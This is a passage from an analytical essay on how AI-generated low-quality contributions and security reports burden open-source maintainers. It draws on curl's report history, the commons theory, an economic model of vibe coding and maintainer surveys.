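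The objection answers some of the complaints better than others. A capable AI reviewer could notice that a pull request had bypassed the permission check, and it wouldn't get tired by the thirtieth one of the day. It would be less help with a change that works but that the project doesn't want, because somebody still has to decide what the program is for. It also wouldn't help the people who enjoyed reading one another's code. Even if the prediction is correct, people have to review code until projects hand that work over to machines, so the developers who posted in 2025 would still have a backlog.

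Baltes and colleagues draw advice for three groups from the posts. They want tool developers to focus more on helping people check code and less on generating it faster. A tool could show where the AI was unsure, flag any change to tests, security or outside services, keep changes small, and record which parts AI wrote. A flag on altered tests would have drawn attention to several of the failures that posters described. They advise team leads to stop rewarding volume, give weight to review effort, defects and rework, let developers decide when to use AI, and require authors to explain their changes. They advise educators to restrict AI in early courses and test understanding through oral exams, live coding and in-person walkthroughs. A volunteer maintainer can adopt the size limits and require explanations, but has no say in what a contributor's employer rewards or what a university teaches.

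## Whether code review fits the theory of the commons

The right remedy for slop depends on whether it is more like overuse of a shared resource or more like spam. People who share a resource can agree on rules for using it, but people don't negotiate with spammers. In the commons article, Baltes and colleagues treat reviewers' time as a shared resource that slop overuses. The reviewing time that contributors take up is an externality, but a tragedy of the commons also requires that the supply of reviewing shrink.

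### An example in hours

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a merged change is worth ten hours of work to its author, who wants to show it to employers. The author drafts it with AI in half an hour, the project accepts one such change in ten, and each review takes an hour. On average, a submission is worth one hour to the author and takes half an hour to draft, so the author gains half an hour. The reviewer loses an hour, so together they are half an hour worse off.

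Before AI, drafting the change took eight hours, and the more careful result had an even chance of acceptance. The expected benefit was worth five hours, so the author would not have submitted anything.

With AI, submitting a change is worthwhile for the author if its chance of acceptance is above 5%, but worthwhile for the author and reviewer together only if the chance is above 15%. When drafting took eight hours, those thresholds were 80% and 90%. The gap is ten percentage points in both cases because the hour of review has always fallen on the reviewer, so the externality existed before AI. But a change used to need at least an 80% chance of acceptance to be worthwhile for its author, and few people could write one that good. Now a 10% chance is enough, and almost anyone with a chatbot can produce such a change.

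The example leaves out the program's users. If each merged change also saved them more than five hours in total, the submissions would be worthwhile even if nine in ten were rejected. A fix to a component that thousands of programs rely on could easily save that much, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that submissions are wasteful.

### Congestion and lasting damage

The six reviewers in the 2025 posts faced 30 pull requests a day. If each review takes half an hour and each reviewer can spare two hours a day, the team has 12 hours, enough for 24 requests, and six are left over every day. After 20 working days, 120 requests are waiting, which is five days' work. If the reviewers take requests in order, someone who submits a careful fix waits a week before anyone opens it. The team could keep up by cutting each review to 24 minutes, but it would miss more faults.

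Here contributors harm one another as well as the reviewers, as Hardin's herders do. But his pasture ends in ruin, and a review backlog may not. Like rush-hour traffic, too many requests cause delays without lasting damage, because the reviewers have another 12 hours tomorrow however many requests arrived today. If requests fell to 18 a day, the team would clear the backlog of 120 in another 20 working days.

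Lasting damage requires something more, such as a loss of reviewers, which the 2025 posts mostly predicted and seldom reported.

Baltes and colleagues also count codebases and public tutorials among the shared resources. Nobody uses up a tutorial by reading it, but people can spoil it by adding errors. Hardin's essay also covers this kind of harm, as pollution, where people put something harmful into a commons instead of taking something out.

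The companies that sell AI tools may fit this version best. They train their models on public code and writing, which their tools can fill with mistakes. According to Baltes and colleagues, they risk a tragedy of their own. Each company helps to spoil something it needs, unlike a student who sends a single pull request and never returns.

### Who can close the gate

Economists classify resources by rivalry and excludability. A resource is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep people from using it. The resources most prone to a tragedy of the commons are rival but not easily excludable, like fish in the open sea.

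Source code is not rival, because a million people can copy a program and leave just as much of it for everyone else. In *Working in Public*, Nadia Eghbal identified maintainers' attention as the scarce resource. An hour a maintainer spends on one pull request is not available for another. Eghbal called a contribution "extractive" if handling it takes more of maintainers' effort than it is worth to the project. Learner's July 2026 article in the Financial Times magazine, *After the vibe-code revolution, who’s going to pick up the garbage*, applied the term to contributions made with AI. The maintainers Learner interviewed agreed that these were often useless or irrelevant.

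Reviewers' attention is rival, but maintainers can fairly easily exclude outsiders from it. An open-source license lets strangers copy the code but doesn't oblige maintainers to read their contributions. Steve Ruiz, who created the digital whiteboard tool tldraw, closed the project to outside contributions in January 2026 after receiving a large amount of low-quality AI-generated code. GitHub has added a setting that turns off pull requests entirely, according to *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, a blog post by a maintainer of more than 300 projects. Review is therefore a commons only while maintainers choose to accept outside contributions.

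Closing a project to outside contributions can also deprive it of future maintainers. Newcomers who sent small fixes used to learn the project gradually, and some eventually became maintainers. Ruiz doubts that this still works when a newcomer just points an AI tool at the code. He asked why he would want someone else to write the code if that is now the easy part. His argument is strongest for contributors who bring only the AI's output. It is weaker for someone who reports that the whiteboard fails on an unusual tablet, because Ruiz may not know about the problem.

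Security reports are harder for maintainers to refuse than pull requests. A project can do without a stranger's new feature, but maintainers who stop reading security reports may miss a flaw that attackers are already using.

A manager in a company can limit the number of changes each team submits, hire more reviewers, or charge review time to the team that asks for it. Employers who reward volume without adding reviewers also suffer from the resulting delays and mistakes. The six reviewers in the 2025 post worked for a company, so their backlog is better evidence of bad management than of a tragedy of the commons.

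Contributors also differ in how much they depend on a project's reviewers. Baltes and colleagues point out that the same developer can submit changes and review other people's. A regular contributor who does both suffers when the queue grows, as a herder suffers from a bare pasture. A job seeker who sends changes to fifty projects doesn't depend on any one of them and can move on when it closes. The job seeker therefore has even less reason for restraint than Hardin's herder, and little interest in helping the regular contributors make rules.

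### Attack, spam and lost signals

In May 2025 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, described the same overload by posting "We are effectively being DDoSed", according to *OSS Is Going Just Great*, a timeline of events in open source. In a DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack, many computers flood a server with requests until it can no longer respond to real users.

Comparing the reports to an attack explains the queue as well as the commons does, but it implies different behavior from the senders. An attacker gains from the disruption itself and would keep sending reports after a project stopped paying for them, whereas a herder would stop adding cows that no longer earned money. An attack can also come from a handful of people, and blocking them would then end it. That same May, curl began immediately banning people who submitted slop. The attack is only "effectively" one,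 though, because many of the people responsible mean well.

Spammers, unlike attackers, want a response, and they can tolerate many failures. In the example measured in hours, an author who needs three minutes to produce a change benefits on average if more than 0.5% of their changes are accepted. If slop is spam, acceptance rates should fall as the tools get faster, and the same people should send similar changes to many unrelated projects.

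Some of this behavior is older than AI. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, told Learner that people used to run a spellchecker over its documentation and submit the output as a pull request. He thinks many of today's low-effort contributors just want to put "Python contributor" on a CV.

If slop is an attack or spam, a project that filters out the bad submissions should have time to read the good ones. The commons account predicts that good submissions can also overwhelm reviewers, because they use the same limited review time. Two cases from 2026 favor the commons account on this point. In May, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were running the same AI tools and reporting the same bugs. Duplicate reports waste reviewers' time even when the bug is real. Stenberg reported that by October, invented security reports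 had largely disappeared from curl, but accurate AI-assisted reports still arrived in high volume.

Another explanation is that effort no longer signals quality, which could overload reviewers even if the number of submissions stayed the same. Suppose a project receives 20 pull requests a week, half of them bad, and a reviewer used to recognize each bad one in a minute by its clumsy formatting. The bad ones took ten minutes a week. If AI makes them look as polished as the good ones and each now takes half an hour to identify, they take five hours. This increase doesn't follow from Hardin's argument, which depends on the number of cattle.

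Losing the signal should hurt honest newcomers most, because reviewers who can't judge strangers by their code will fall back on reputation. It also makes good work less rewarding. A maintainer quoted in *Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?*, a personal blog post, said programmers used to earn respect for their code, but now nobody can tell whether they worked hard on it.

This explanation allows for a recovery that Hardin's does not. Learner compares contributions to a currency that is losing its value. If contributions stop impressing employers, people have less reason to send them. In the earlier example, if a merged change is worth five hours to its author instead of ten, the expected gain from a half-hour draft falls to zero. However, employers may take years to change their view, and bug bounties would still pay cash.

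### When maintainers hear too little from users

This argument has become mixed up with a separate one about AI and open source. The commons article describes maintainers hearing from too many people, whereas *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, January 2026) describes them hearing from too few. Vibe coding means building software by telling an AI agent what you want, often without reading the code it writes. The agent chooses and assembles open-source packages, which are ready-made components, and the person may never learn which ones it used. The paper presents a theoretical model of how vibe coding affects the supply of these packages.

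In the model, developers first decide whether to build a package. They do the work before they know how good the result will be. Most packages turn out mediocre and a few turn out excellent. Developers keep entering until the expected reward just covers the cost of building.

Each developer then learns the package's quality and decides whether to share it. Sharing has a fixed cost for packaging, documentation and maintenance, and earns the developer a reward for each user. Better packages attract more users, so developers publish only those above the quality cutoff at which the total reward equals the cost of sharing. Published packages also make new software cheaper to build, so both growth and decline in open source are self-reinforcing.

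Users choose a package and then decide whether to use it directly or through AI. If AI-mediated use is *z* times as productive as direct use, the share of use that goes through AI is

*v* = *z*^*θ* / (1 + *z*^*θ*),

where *θ* measures how readily people switch between the two. With *θ* set at 3, half of all use goes through AI when the two are equally productive. The share rises to 70% when AI is a third more productive.

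The most important assumption is that maintainers benefit only from direct users, who read the documentation, report bugs and notice what the maintainer has for sale. Koren and colleagues call this the traditional business model. Under it, the average reward per user is proportional to 1 − *v*, where *v* is the share of use that goes through AI, so the reward falls by 70% when that share is 70%.

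"Reward" includes reputation and career prospects as well as money. Learner published a free program that traces the downstream paths of rivers, and says its popularity led to a job at the Financial Times. If people had used the program only through an AI agent, they might not have known who made it.

The table shows results calculated from the model's equations when *v* is 70%, using the paper's preferred values (including *θ* = 3). Each change is relative to a world without vibe coding.

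| Who uses AI, and what AI users give back | Packages built | Packages shared | Average quality of shared packages | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only developers use AI | +16% | No change | +5% | +5% |
| Users do too, and AI users give nothing back | −74% | −70% | −5% | −36% |
| Users do too, and AI users give back half as much as direct users | −32% | −35% | +1% | +14% |

When only developers use AI, open source benefits, because packages become easier to build and people still deal with maintainers directly. Koren and colleagues treat this as the short-run case.

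In the second row, users are worse off despite having better tools. The option of using AI makes a given package about 49% more useful on average, but that doesn't make up for the loss of 70% of packages. Koren and colleagues say in their introduction that the quality cutoff for sharing rises in this case, but their equations imply that it falls by about 5%. So many developers give up that weaker packages face less competition.

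The third row shows how much the bleak result depends on AI users giving back almost nothing. At 70% AI use, users are better off than before as long as the average reward per user stays above about 55% of its old level. Koren and colleagues emphasize the more demanding target of keeping as many developers building packages as before, which allows the reward to fall by only about 11%. But even in this model, users can be better off with fewer packages.

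For the losses to occur, people must also switch between using a package directly and using it through AI more readily than they switch between packages. This is plausible, since both routes lead to the same package. But Koren and colleagues had no direct estimate of switching between open-source packages, so they used a figure from a study of the American video game market between 1994 and 2002.

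### Evidence for and against the model

Koren and colleagues draw their evidence of disappearing engagement largely from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages. They cite research finding that ChatGPT cut activity on Stack Overflow by about a quarter within six months, compared with similar sites whose users had limited access to the chatbot.

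The number of new questions on Stack Overflow has continued to fall. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, counted 986 in September 2026, down from a peak of about 207,000 in March 2014. The decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation. The decline shows that programmers ask one another fewer questions in public. Stack Overflow isn't an open-source project, so its decline doesn't show that maintainers have stopped maintaining.

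Tailwind is closer to the model because its revenue fell as its use grew. Its creator, Adam Wathan, reported in January 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although the toolkit was more popular than ever. But Tailwind is a single company that depended on people visiting its website.

Learner's article describes a broader test in which Koren's group ran experiments with six coding models. The group found that packages the models often recommended gained many downloads, but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers.

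So far, however, developers are publishing more packages. On PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, the number of new packages grew by 26% a year before ChatGPT and by 1% a year between December 2022 and January 2025. After coding agents arrived in February 2025, growth rose to 23%. On crates.io, the equivalent for the Rust language, growth over the same periods went from 39% to 19% and then to 123%. Malo and colleagues also found faster growth after February 2025 when they screened out many short-lived packages. They warn that the timing doesn't prove that agents caused the faster growth, and that spam and changes in the collections' policies may have contributed.

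These figures don't refute the model's long-run prediction, but they point to a cost that it holds fixed, the cost of sharing a package. AI can lower this cost by writing documentation and preparing releases. In the model, the number of shared packages is proportional to the reward per user divided by the cost of sharing, so if AI cut that cost by 70%, it would cancel out a 70% fall in the reward. But the cost also includes years of maintenance, which AI may reduce by much less and which counts of new packages don't measure.

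Critics have mostly attacked the assumption about rewards. *Will "Vibe Coding" Kill Open Source?* objects that the vast majority of maintainers earn nothing, and that the projects that make money rely on sponsors, grants and support contracts. This is a fair objection to a model of income, but it is weaker against a model that counts reputation, since the same post accepts that maintainers lose motivation when users don't know whose work they are using.

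Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, accepts that companies like Tailwind are in trouble but argues that the paper confuses one business model with open source itself, which is a way for communities to develop software together. His example is OpenClaw, a largely vibe-coded project that had become the 14th most popular on GitHub within three months, as of February 2026.

A more recent case also suggests that AI-built projects can attract plenty of human attention. In autumn 2026 the makers of the Craft suite used AI to build open-source counterparts to well-known office and creative programs. When Malo and colleagues examined the suite, it had been public for 12 days and 876 outsiders had opened pull requests.

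However, people choose OpenClaw and Craft by name. An agent may install a small component that its user never hears about, and that component's maintainer is more exposed to the loss that Koren and colleagues model. They acknowledge that they treat packages as alike except in quality, and that some kinds of package could gain while others lose.

Whitacre's distinction also matters for how much of open source is at risk. Koren and colleagues calculate that if AI users give nothing back, maintainers would need about 84% of their rewards to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company sponsorship. They say many parts of open source fall well short of this, but they offer little evidence. They do cite an estimate that organizations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through the labor of their own employees. An employee paid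 to maintain a package can carry on when visits to its documentation decline.

Lost engagement is easy to confuse with slop because both can make a maintainer give up. Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty because too many people were sending reports, whereas Koren and colleagues' theory predicts that users will send fewer. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review from August, nonetheless treats the end of the bounty as a real-world instance of the theory. Koren and colleagues also blur the two. Their short-run case predicts more low-quality projects that developers never share, and they link this to the false security reports that curl received, but unshared projects take up none of a reviewer's time.

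A maintainer can have both problems at once, with fewer people reading the documentation and more agents sending pull requests. The remedies can then conflict. Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies pay maintainers according to how often agents use their packages, much as Spotify pays musicians. These payments would replace some of the lost reward but would shorten the review queue only if maintainers spent the money on reviewing. Closing a project to outsiders would shorten the queue immediately but cut off some of the people whose interest had made the work worthwhile.

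## What maintainers report from their own projects and in surveys

Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *ignore the slop* in October 2026 that invented security reports had practically stopped reaching the project, but its security team has more work than it had when slop was at its worst. He has published figures on curl's security reports throughout the spread of AI tools. They show in unusual detail how AI changed one project's workload, and they can be used to test the prediction that good submissions can overwhelm reviewers too.

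### From slop to real flaws at curl

People who think they have found a security flaw in curl report it privately to a small team, which tries to fix real flaws before attackers learn about them. Stenberg estimates that about one report in six used to be right. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that he put the rate at one in 20 or 30 in a talk on February 1, 2026. The team therefore had to investigate three to five times as many reports to find each real flaw. *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (Axios, 2026) also puts the share of legitimate reports in 2025 below 5%.

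A report from May 2025 shows why false reports could take so long to dismiss. The sender claimed to have found a new way to attack curl through HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. The sender included a demonstration and a log from a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs. But the function the report centered on did not exist in curl, and the log was fake. Stenberg told his audience that he had wasted far too much time on the report because he was still inexperienced with such reports.

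According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, Stenberg counted two slop reports in 2023, six in 2024 and 37 in 2025. The 37 can't be all of that year's wrong reports. In autumn 2025 curl was receiving two or three reports a week, and more than nine in ten were wrong. At that rate, 37 would be roughly a quarter to a third of a year's total. Stenberg probably counted only the blatant cases. Some of the other wrong reports may have been slop that he couldn't prove, and some were surely honest mistakes, since five reports in six were wrong even before AI.

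Stenberg suspected that people sent slop for the money. curl paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and he said this was why every report came labeled critical. The project stopped paying at the start of February 2026. Three days after his talk, Stenberg wrote that early data suggested the change might not make much difference. It was too early to tell, but someone in his audience had given a better reason to doubt that ending payments would help. That person's project had never offered a bounty, yet its security reports had increased by 600%.

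In March curl went back to HackerOne, a commercial platform for security reports, after trying GitHub and finding it inadequate. Stenberg dates the change in quality to that move. His newsletter *Daniel's week* reported that seven reports arrived in the week to April 11 and the team confirmed one. On April 22 he said that slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to its 2024 level or slightly above it, at 15% to 16%.

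The bounty ended, the platform changed and AI tools improved within a few months of one another, so it's hard to say which caused the decline in slop. Better tools are the most likely explanation. When Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects saw the same trend, developers from more than two dozen, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, said they did. Those projects probably didn't all change their bounties or platforms that spring. Stenberg calls the poll unscientific, and people who had noticed nothing unusual had less reason to reply. But he had spent years denouncing slop in public, so he had little reason to announce that it was over unless he believed it.

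### More good reports, more work

The share of correct reports returned to its earlier level, but the workload remained higher because many more reports were arriving. In May, Stenberg said they were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. The table combines these figures with his estimates of the share of reports that were correct, scaling later periods from a notional 100 reports in 2024.

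| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | About 15% | About 15 |
| 2025 | 200–250 | 3–5% | About 7–12 |
| Spring 2026 | 400–500 | 15–16% | About 60–80 |

These results are rough because Stenberg's figures are rough. They suggest that the team was confirming vulnerabilities at least four times as fast in spring 2026 as in 2024, and that the increase from 2025 was even larger.

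A report of a real vulnerability takes longer to handle than a false report. The team has to check the claim, judge how serious the flaw is, write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code, and publish an advisory. If a false report takes two hours and a real one takes 16, the middle of each range in the table gives about 410 hours of work in 2024, 580 in 2025 and 1,900 at the spring 2026 rate. With these invented times, the rise in slop adds 170 hours and the later rise in good reports adds about 1,300.

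Reports that don't describe a vulnerability often still help. Stenberg wrote in a 2026 post that about 43% of the reports curl received earlier that year described what the team calls "just a bug". Including confirmed vulnerabilities, nearly 60% of the reports identified a real problem. The rest presumably include duplicates and misunderstandings, so Stenberg's remark in October that the reports are "typically accurate and correct" may slightly overstate the accuracy of those from earlier in the year.

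People still have to work out which reports matter. In May 2026, somebody with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws, used it to scan curl's code. The model labeled five findings as confirmed vulnerabilities, but after several hours of checking, the security team agreed with one. Another AI scanner produced 45 findings, of which five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining finding was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

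By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them and had twelve vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project. He wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time, and that he might soon have to reduce them. He began the June 5 edition of *Daniel's week* by apologizing for several missed weeks, which he attributed to travel and being swamped with work. By then thirteen vulnerabilities were waiting.

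The flaws were mostly minor. Stenberg reported in May that every vulnerability found in the past few years had been of low or medium severity, and that curl had published its last high-severity one in October 2023. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, saw this as the good news in Stenberg's account, since it suggested that curl was solid. In autumn 2026, however, a report revealed what Stenberg called "a rather significant flaw", which a team that had stopped reading reports to get some rest would have missed. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), he announced that the project would bring its next release forward to October 14 to fix it, along with 21 less serious ones.

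This kind of overload fits Hardin's pasture less well than slop does. A cow that does more harm than good should not be on the pasture, but a report of a real flaw in curl may be worth far more than the day it takes a few maintainers to handle, because it helps the users of the billions of devices that run curl. Everyone would benefit from a larger team, but preventing the report would leave them worse off.

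Economists would call this a public good that too few people pay for. In May, Stenberg said that companies that depend on curl should buy support contracts so that the project could pay more developers. He has an interest in saying this because he is one of the people who sell that support, but he also said that he didn't expect anything significant to change.

### Whether a long report is slop

Almost every report now comes with hundreds of lines of convoluted and repetitive explanation. Stenberg finds this annoying but, unlike Baltes and colleagues, doesn't call it slop, because to him the word implies that the content is wrong, misleading or otherwise bad.

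The definition that Baltes and colleagues borrowed partly supports each side. These reports take little effort and people can send them in bulk, but one that correctly identifies a flaw has substance. The easiest way to reconcile the two views is to call the padding slop, not the whole report. Stenberg describes a good report as one in which a person briefly explains the problem in the first paragraph and attaches the rest.

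How curl's history bears on the commons argument depends on whether padding counts as slop. If it does, curl never stopped receiving slop, and reviewers still spend time on it. If it doesn't, the team became busier even though slop went away, so slop was not the main threat to the team's capacity.

Stenberg's view fits the workload better. If padding adds 25 minutes to each report, it adds about 190 hours at the spring rate in the table, or a tenth of the total. Short summaries would save those hours, but the team would still have to fix the vulnerabilities. AI has also made one part of the job easier, because reports now often include a good "reproducer" (a set of steps or a small program that triggers the problem), which reporters used to find difficult to produce.

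Padding also does harm beyond the time it takes up. Stenberg calls it rude to let an AI do the talking, and thinks open source depends on people communicating with one another. Other maintainers agree. Wasser's *When the Human Disappears* (2026) describes a discussion at the 2026 EuroPython, a conference for users of the Python language, where fifteen maintainers talked about AI for more than two hours and kept returning to the loss of human connection. People who chose to join that discussion probably care about the subject more than most, but the loss they described would remain even if every AI-written contribution were correct.

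### The Linux kernel and other projects

The Linux kernel's security team has a similar problem with duplicate reports, which Linus Torvalds complained about in May 2026. Reports to the kernel's security list are private to keep attackers from reading them, so reporters can't check whether someone else has already reported the same bug. The first report of a bug may be well worth reading, but the fifth adds little, even though the person who sent it did the same thing as the first reporter.

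Duplicate reports are also hard to spot. Stenberg noticed that curl was receiving very detailed ones, which he took as a sign that AI had written them. When two long reports describe the same flaw in different words, a reviewer has to understand both before discarding either. If the first report takes two hours to review and each duplicate takes half an hour, five reports of one bug take four hours. The duplicates together waste half of that time, even if every contributor was careful and correct.

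Other projects were still struggling with false reports in early 2026. Marty Haught of Ruby Central, the organization behind the package manager RubyGems, told LeadDev in February that the volume of reports had grown tenfold and that RubyGems hadn't seen a valid one in months. Many of the reports looked valid at first. Reviewing a week's reports used to take about 15 minutes and could now take a full day.

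Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios in March about sudden surges in reports of flaws. He estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, but that some now received hundreds at once. He also estimated that each report takes two to eight hours to handle, so a hundred would occupy one person for five to 20 working weeks. Many of the people who sent these reports couldn't answer follow-up questions about the flaws they had supposedly found.

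Robinson's foundation works on this problem and hears from projects in trouble, so his examples are probably worse than average. But his estimate of how many reports a popular project received before AI matches the two or three a week that Stenberg recorded at curl in autumn 2025.

Maintainers who struggle with pull requests describe the problem in more emotional terms. According to OECD's *AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout* (2026), maintainers of Godot, a free toolkit for making video games, reported severe exhaustion and low morale in February 2026 from a surge of low-quality AI-generated pull requests. This source is an entry in a database of AI incidents, and its summary is AI-generated. It is better evidence of how the maintainers felt than of how many pull requests they received. Keeley Hammond, a longtime maintainer of Electron, a toolkit for building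 desktop applications, told LeadDev of receiving twice as many proposals in 2025.

By autumn 2026, maintainers disagreed about whether pull requests had improved as AI tools did, as curl's recovery from slop might suggest they would. In September, Wiles wrote in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* (2026) that popular projects faced a "slop tsunami" and that contributors who were mostly trying to help were overwhelming maintainers. Wiles uses AI enthusiastically, no longer loses afternoons to silly errors, and can build several prototypes in the time that one used to take. Like the pro-AI poster in the 2025 corpus, Wiles benefits from AI but sees harm when everybody else uses it too.

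Bleasel (2026) was more optimistic in *The value of open source*, arguing in October that AI was speeding up maintainers' work, but also noted that a growing number of maintainers had stopped accepting pull requests altogether. Both observations can be true, because a maintainer who uses AI to write code can get a lot done without reading anything from strangers.

Homebrew, a program for installing other software, still accepts outside contributions and has fared better than many projects, partly by using AI to handle the influx of AI slop, according to ITPro's *Will AI ring the death knell for open source?*. A list of projects like Homebrew, or of projects like Godot, would be easy to assemble but would not show which kind is typical.

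### The Linux Foundation's survey

Surveys can reach maintainers who don't write blog posts or give talks. The broadest recent one, *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026) by Sam Boysel and Anni Lai, draws on answers from 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. It was published by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many large projects. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, sponsored the research, with additional support from Futurewei and two of the foundation's own initiatives.

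About one in four incoming pull requests is slop, and the estimate rises to 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. According to the Linux Foundation's October 20 press release, *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, 59% of maintainers had seen contributions grow since the rise of generative AI, as had 69% of those in large projects.

*Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026) notes that the 25% figure comes from estimates by 111 respondents rather than a count of pull requests. To make such an estimate, maintainers have to recall months of work, and a pull request that wasted an evening is easier to remember than ten that went smoothly. Their memories may also be out of date, since *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that the number of pull requests maintainers flagged as slop peaked in May.

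Respondents also had to decide what to call slop. One maintainer might include every pull request that looked AI-written, and another only the useless ones. Respondents would count a person's bad change if it sounded like a chatbot, and might not notice that an agent had written an excellent one.

An average of respondents' estimates can also differ from the overall share of slop, even if every respondent is right. Suppose one project receives ten pull requests, 10% of them slop, and another receives 990, 40% of them slop. The two maintainers' answers average 25%, but slop makes up almost 40% of all the pull requests. The survey's higher figure for large projects suggests that a real gap could exist, though a much smaller one than in this example.

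The survey's respondents were self-selected. Rudra reports that the researchers recruited people through Linux Foundation newsletters, social media, and partners including Red Hat. According to the invitation page, the Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, the survey was open to any contributor or maintainer, took 15 to 20 minutes, and offered a discount on the foundation's training courses. Angry maintainers may have been more likely to take part, which would make the estimate too high, but the most overworked may not have had 20 minutes to spare, which would make it too low.

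These problems make the exact figure unreliable, but the survey is still useful. Maintainers are well placed to know whether they receive more contributions than they used to, and a majority said they did. If the true share of slop were only 2% or 3%, more than a hundred people would be unlikely to put it near 25% on average.

### Burnout and time savings

In large projects, 63% of maintainers named burnout as a concern and 60% named the quality of contributions. Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* says burnout has displaced code quality as the primary concern. The three-point gap is weak evidence for that, since it would amount to about one person if 40 of the respondents maintained large projects. It's safer to say that more than half of these maintainers named each concern.

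In the survey, 64% of large-project maintainers said that AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. Large projects have more people who could share the reviewing, but they also attract more strangers, and a project with more than 50 contributors may still have few reviewers. According to Carter, reviewers increasingly see submissions that look clean at first glance but lack proper testing or an understanding of how the program fits together.

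Respondents who used AI estimated that it cut the time they spent writing code by 52% on average and the time they spent reviewing by more than 40% (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). The benefits were smaller for difficult work, and about one in five said AI made the most complex tasks take longer.

A 40% reduction in review work may be compatible with maintainers' reports that reviews had become longer. The two findings may come from different people, since contributors on small projects also review code. Both could also be true of the same project. If AI cuts the work on each pull request from 30 minutes to 18 but the number of pull requests doubles, the total still rises by 20%. A review can also take less of one person's working time but last more days if the author needs several attempts to fix what the reviewer finds.

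The time savings are also guesses, because respondents compared the time they had spent with the time they thought they would have spent without AI. A programmer who watches an agent produce 300 lines in a minute is likely to remember that minute more clearly than the hour of corrections that followed.

Zorz reports that six in ten contributors said they read AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it, and very few said they sent it unchecked. They may have been describing their intentions, or the survey may have missed careless contributors, who may not read Linux Foundation newsletters. Their answers could also be honest even if maintainers receive many careless pull requests, because a few people can send many when each takes only minutes to make. If 95 careful people send one pull request each and five careless people send six each, then 30 of the 125 pull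 requests are careless, or about a quarter.

In the survey, 71% of maintainers said that AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing, which is encouraging for the supply of future maintainers. But more maintainers thought that newcomers needed extra mentoring than thought they needed less, and mentoring takes time from the same people who review. Only 13% said AI had improved trust in their community, while 53% said it had not. This doesn't show that AI damaged trust, since trust may have stayed the same.

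### Other surveys and "workslop"

A smaller survey from April 2026 had 133 respondents from nearly 100 projects at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts projects for running software across many servers in data centers. More than half thought contributors should always disclose AI assistance, and another 20% thought they should do so in specific cases (CNCF, 2026). CNCF interprets this to mean that maintainers will accept AI-generated code but want to know when to look more closely.

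Companies that sell open-source software are more positive about AI. Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) cites a Linux Foundation study from November 2026 in which 72% of them reported that AI had a net positive effect. This is consistent with the accounts of maintainers who fear burnout, because a company can benefit from faster coding and pay staff to do the extra reviewing, while a volunteer who reviews strangers' code gets only the extra work. A company's representative may also be reporting on revenue and product development without ever having read a pull request.

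Office workers had a similar problem by September 2025. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, a Harvard Business Review article by Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues from Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp, reported a survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States. It defined workslop as AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. An example would be a polished meeting summary that leaves out the decisions. About 40% of respondents had received workslop in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took them nearly two hours to deal with.

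These employees also relied on memory, and a case that took two hours to sort out is easier to remember than one they deleted after a glance. BetterUp sells services meant to improve how people work, so it benefits from attention to the problem. The survey also reflects experiences with the tools of 2025. But it shows that people outside software recognized the same transfer of effort from the person who makes something to the person who receives it.

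The comparison also weakens the claim that slop is especially a problem of commons. If workslop is widespread even though employers lose money on it and could stop it, they must either find it hard to notice or believe that the time the sender saves is worth more than the time the recipient loses. A company closes the commons by deciding who may submit work to whom, but this doesn't remove the incentive to pass on unfinished work.

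### The maintainers a survey can't reach

The commons argument predicts that maintainers will leave faster than others replace them, but surveys of current maintainers are badly suited to measuring this. Someone who gave up a project in 2025 has probably unsubscribed from the newsletters that carried the survey invitation, and would not be counted among the 63% who worried about burnout. If the most exhausted maintainers left, the average mood of those who stayed could improve.

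Testimony has a similar gap, because maintainers who handle reports alone are the most likely to burn out and the least likely to write about it. Stenberg, by contrast, works full time on curl, has a security team and can tell thousands of readers when something is wrong. Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, has expressed most concern about maintainers who work alone. In a statement that RedMonk quotes, he warned that they may not know how common AI-generated reports are, and so may spend a lot of time on a false one before they realize what it is.

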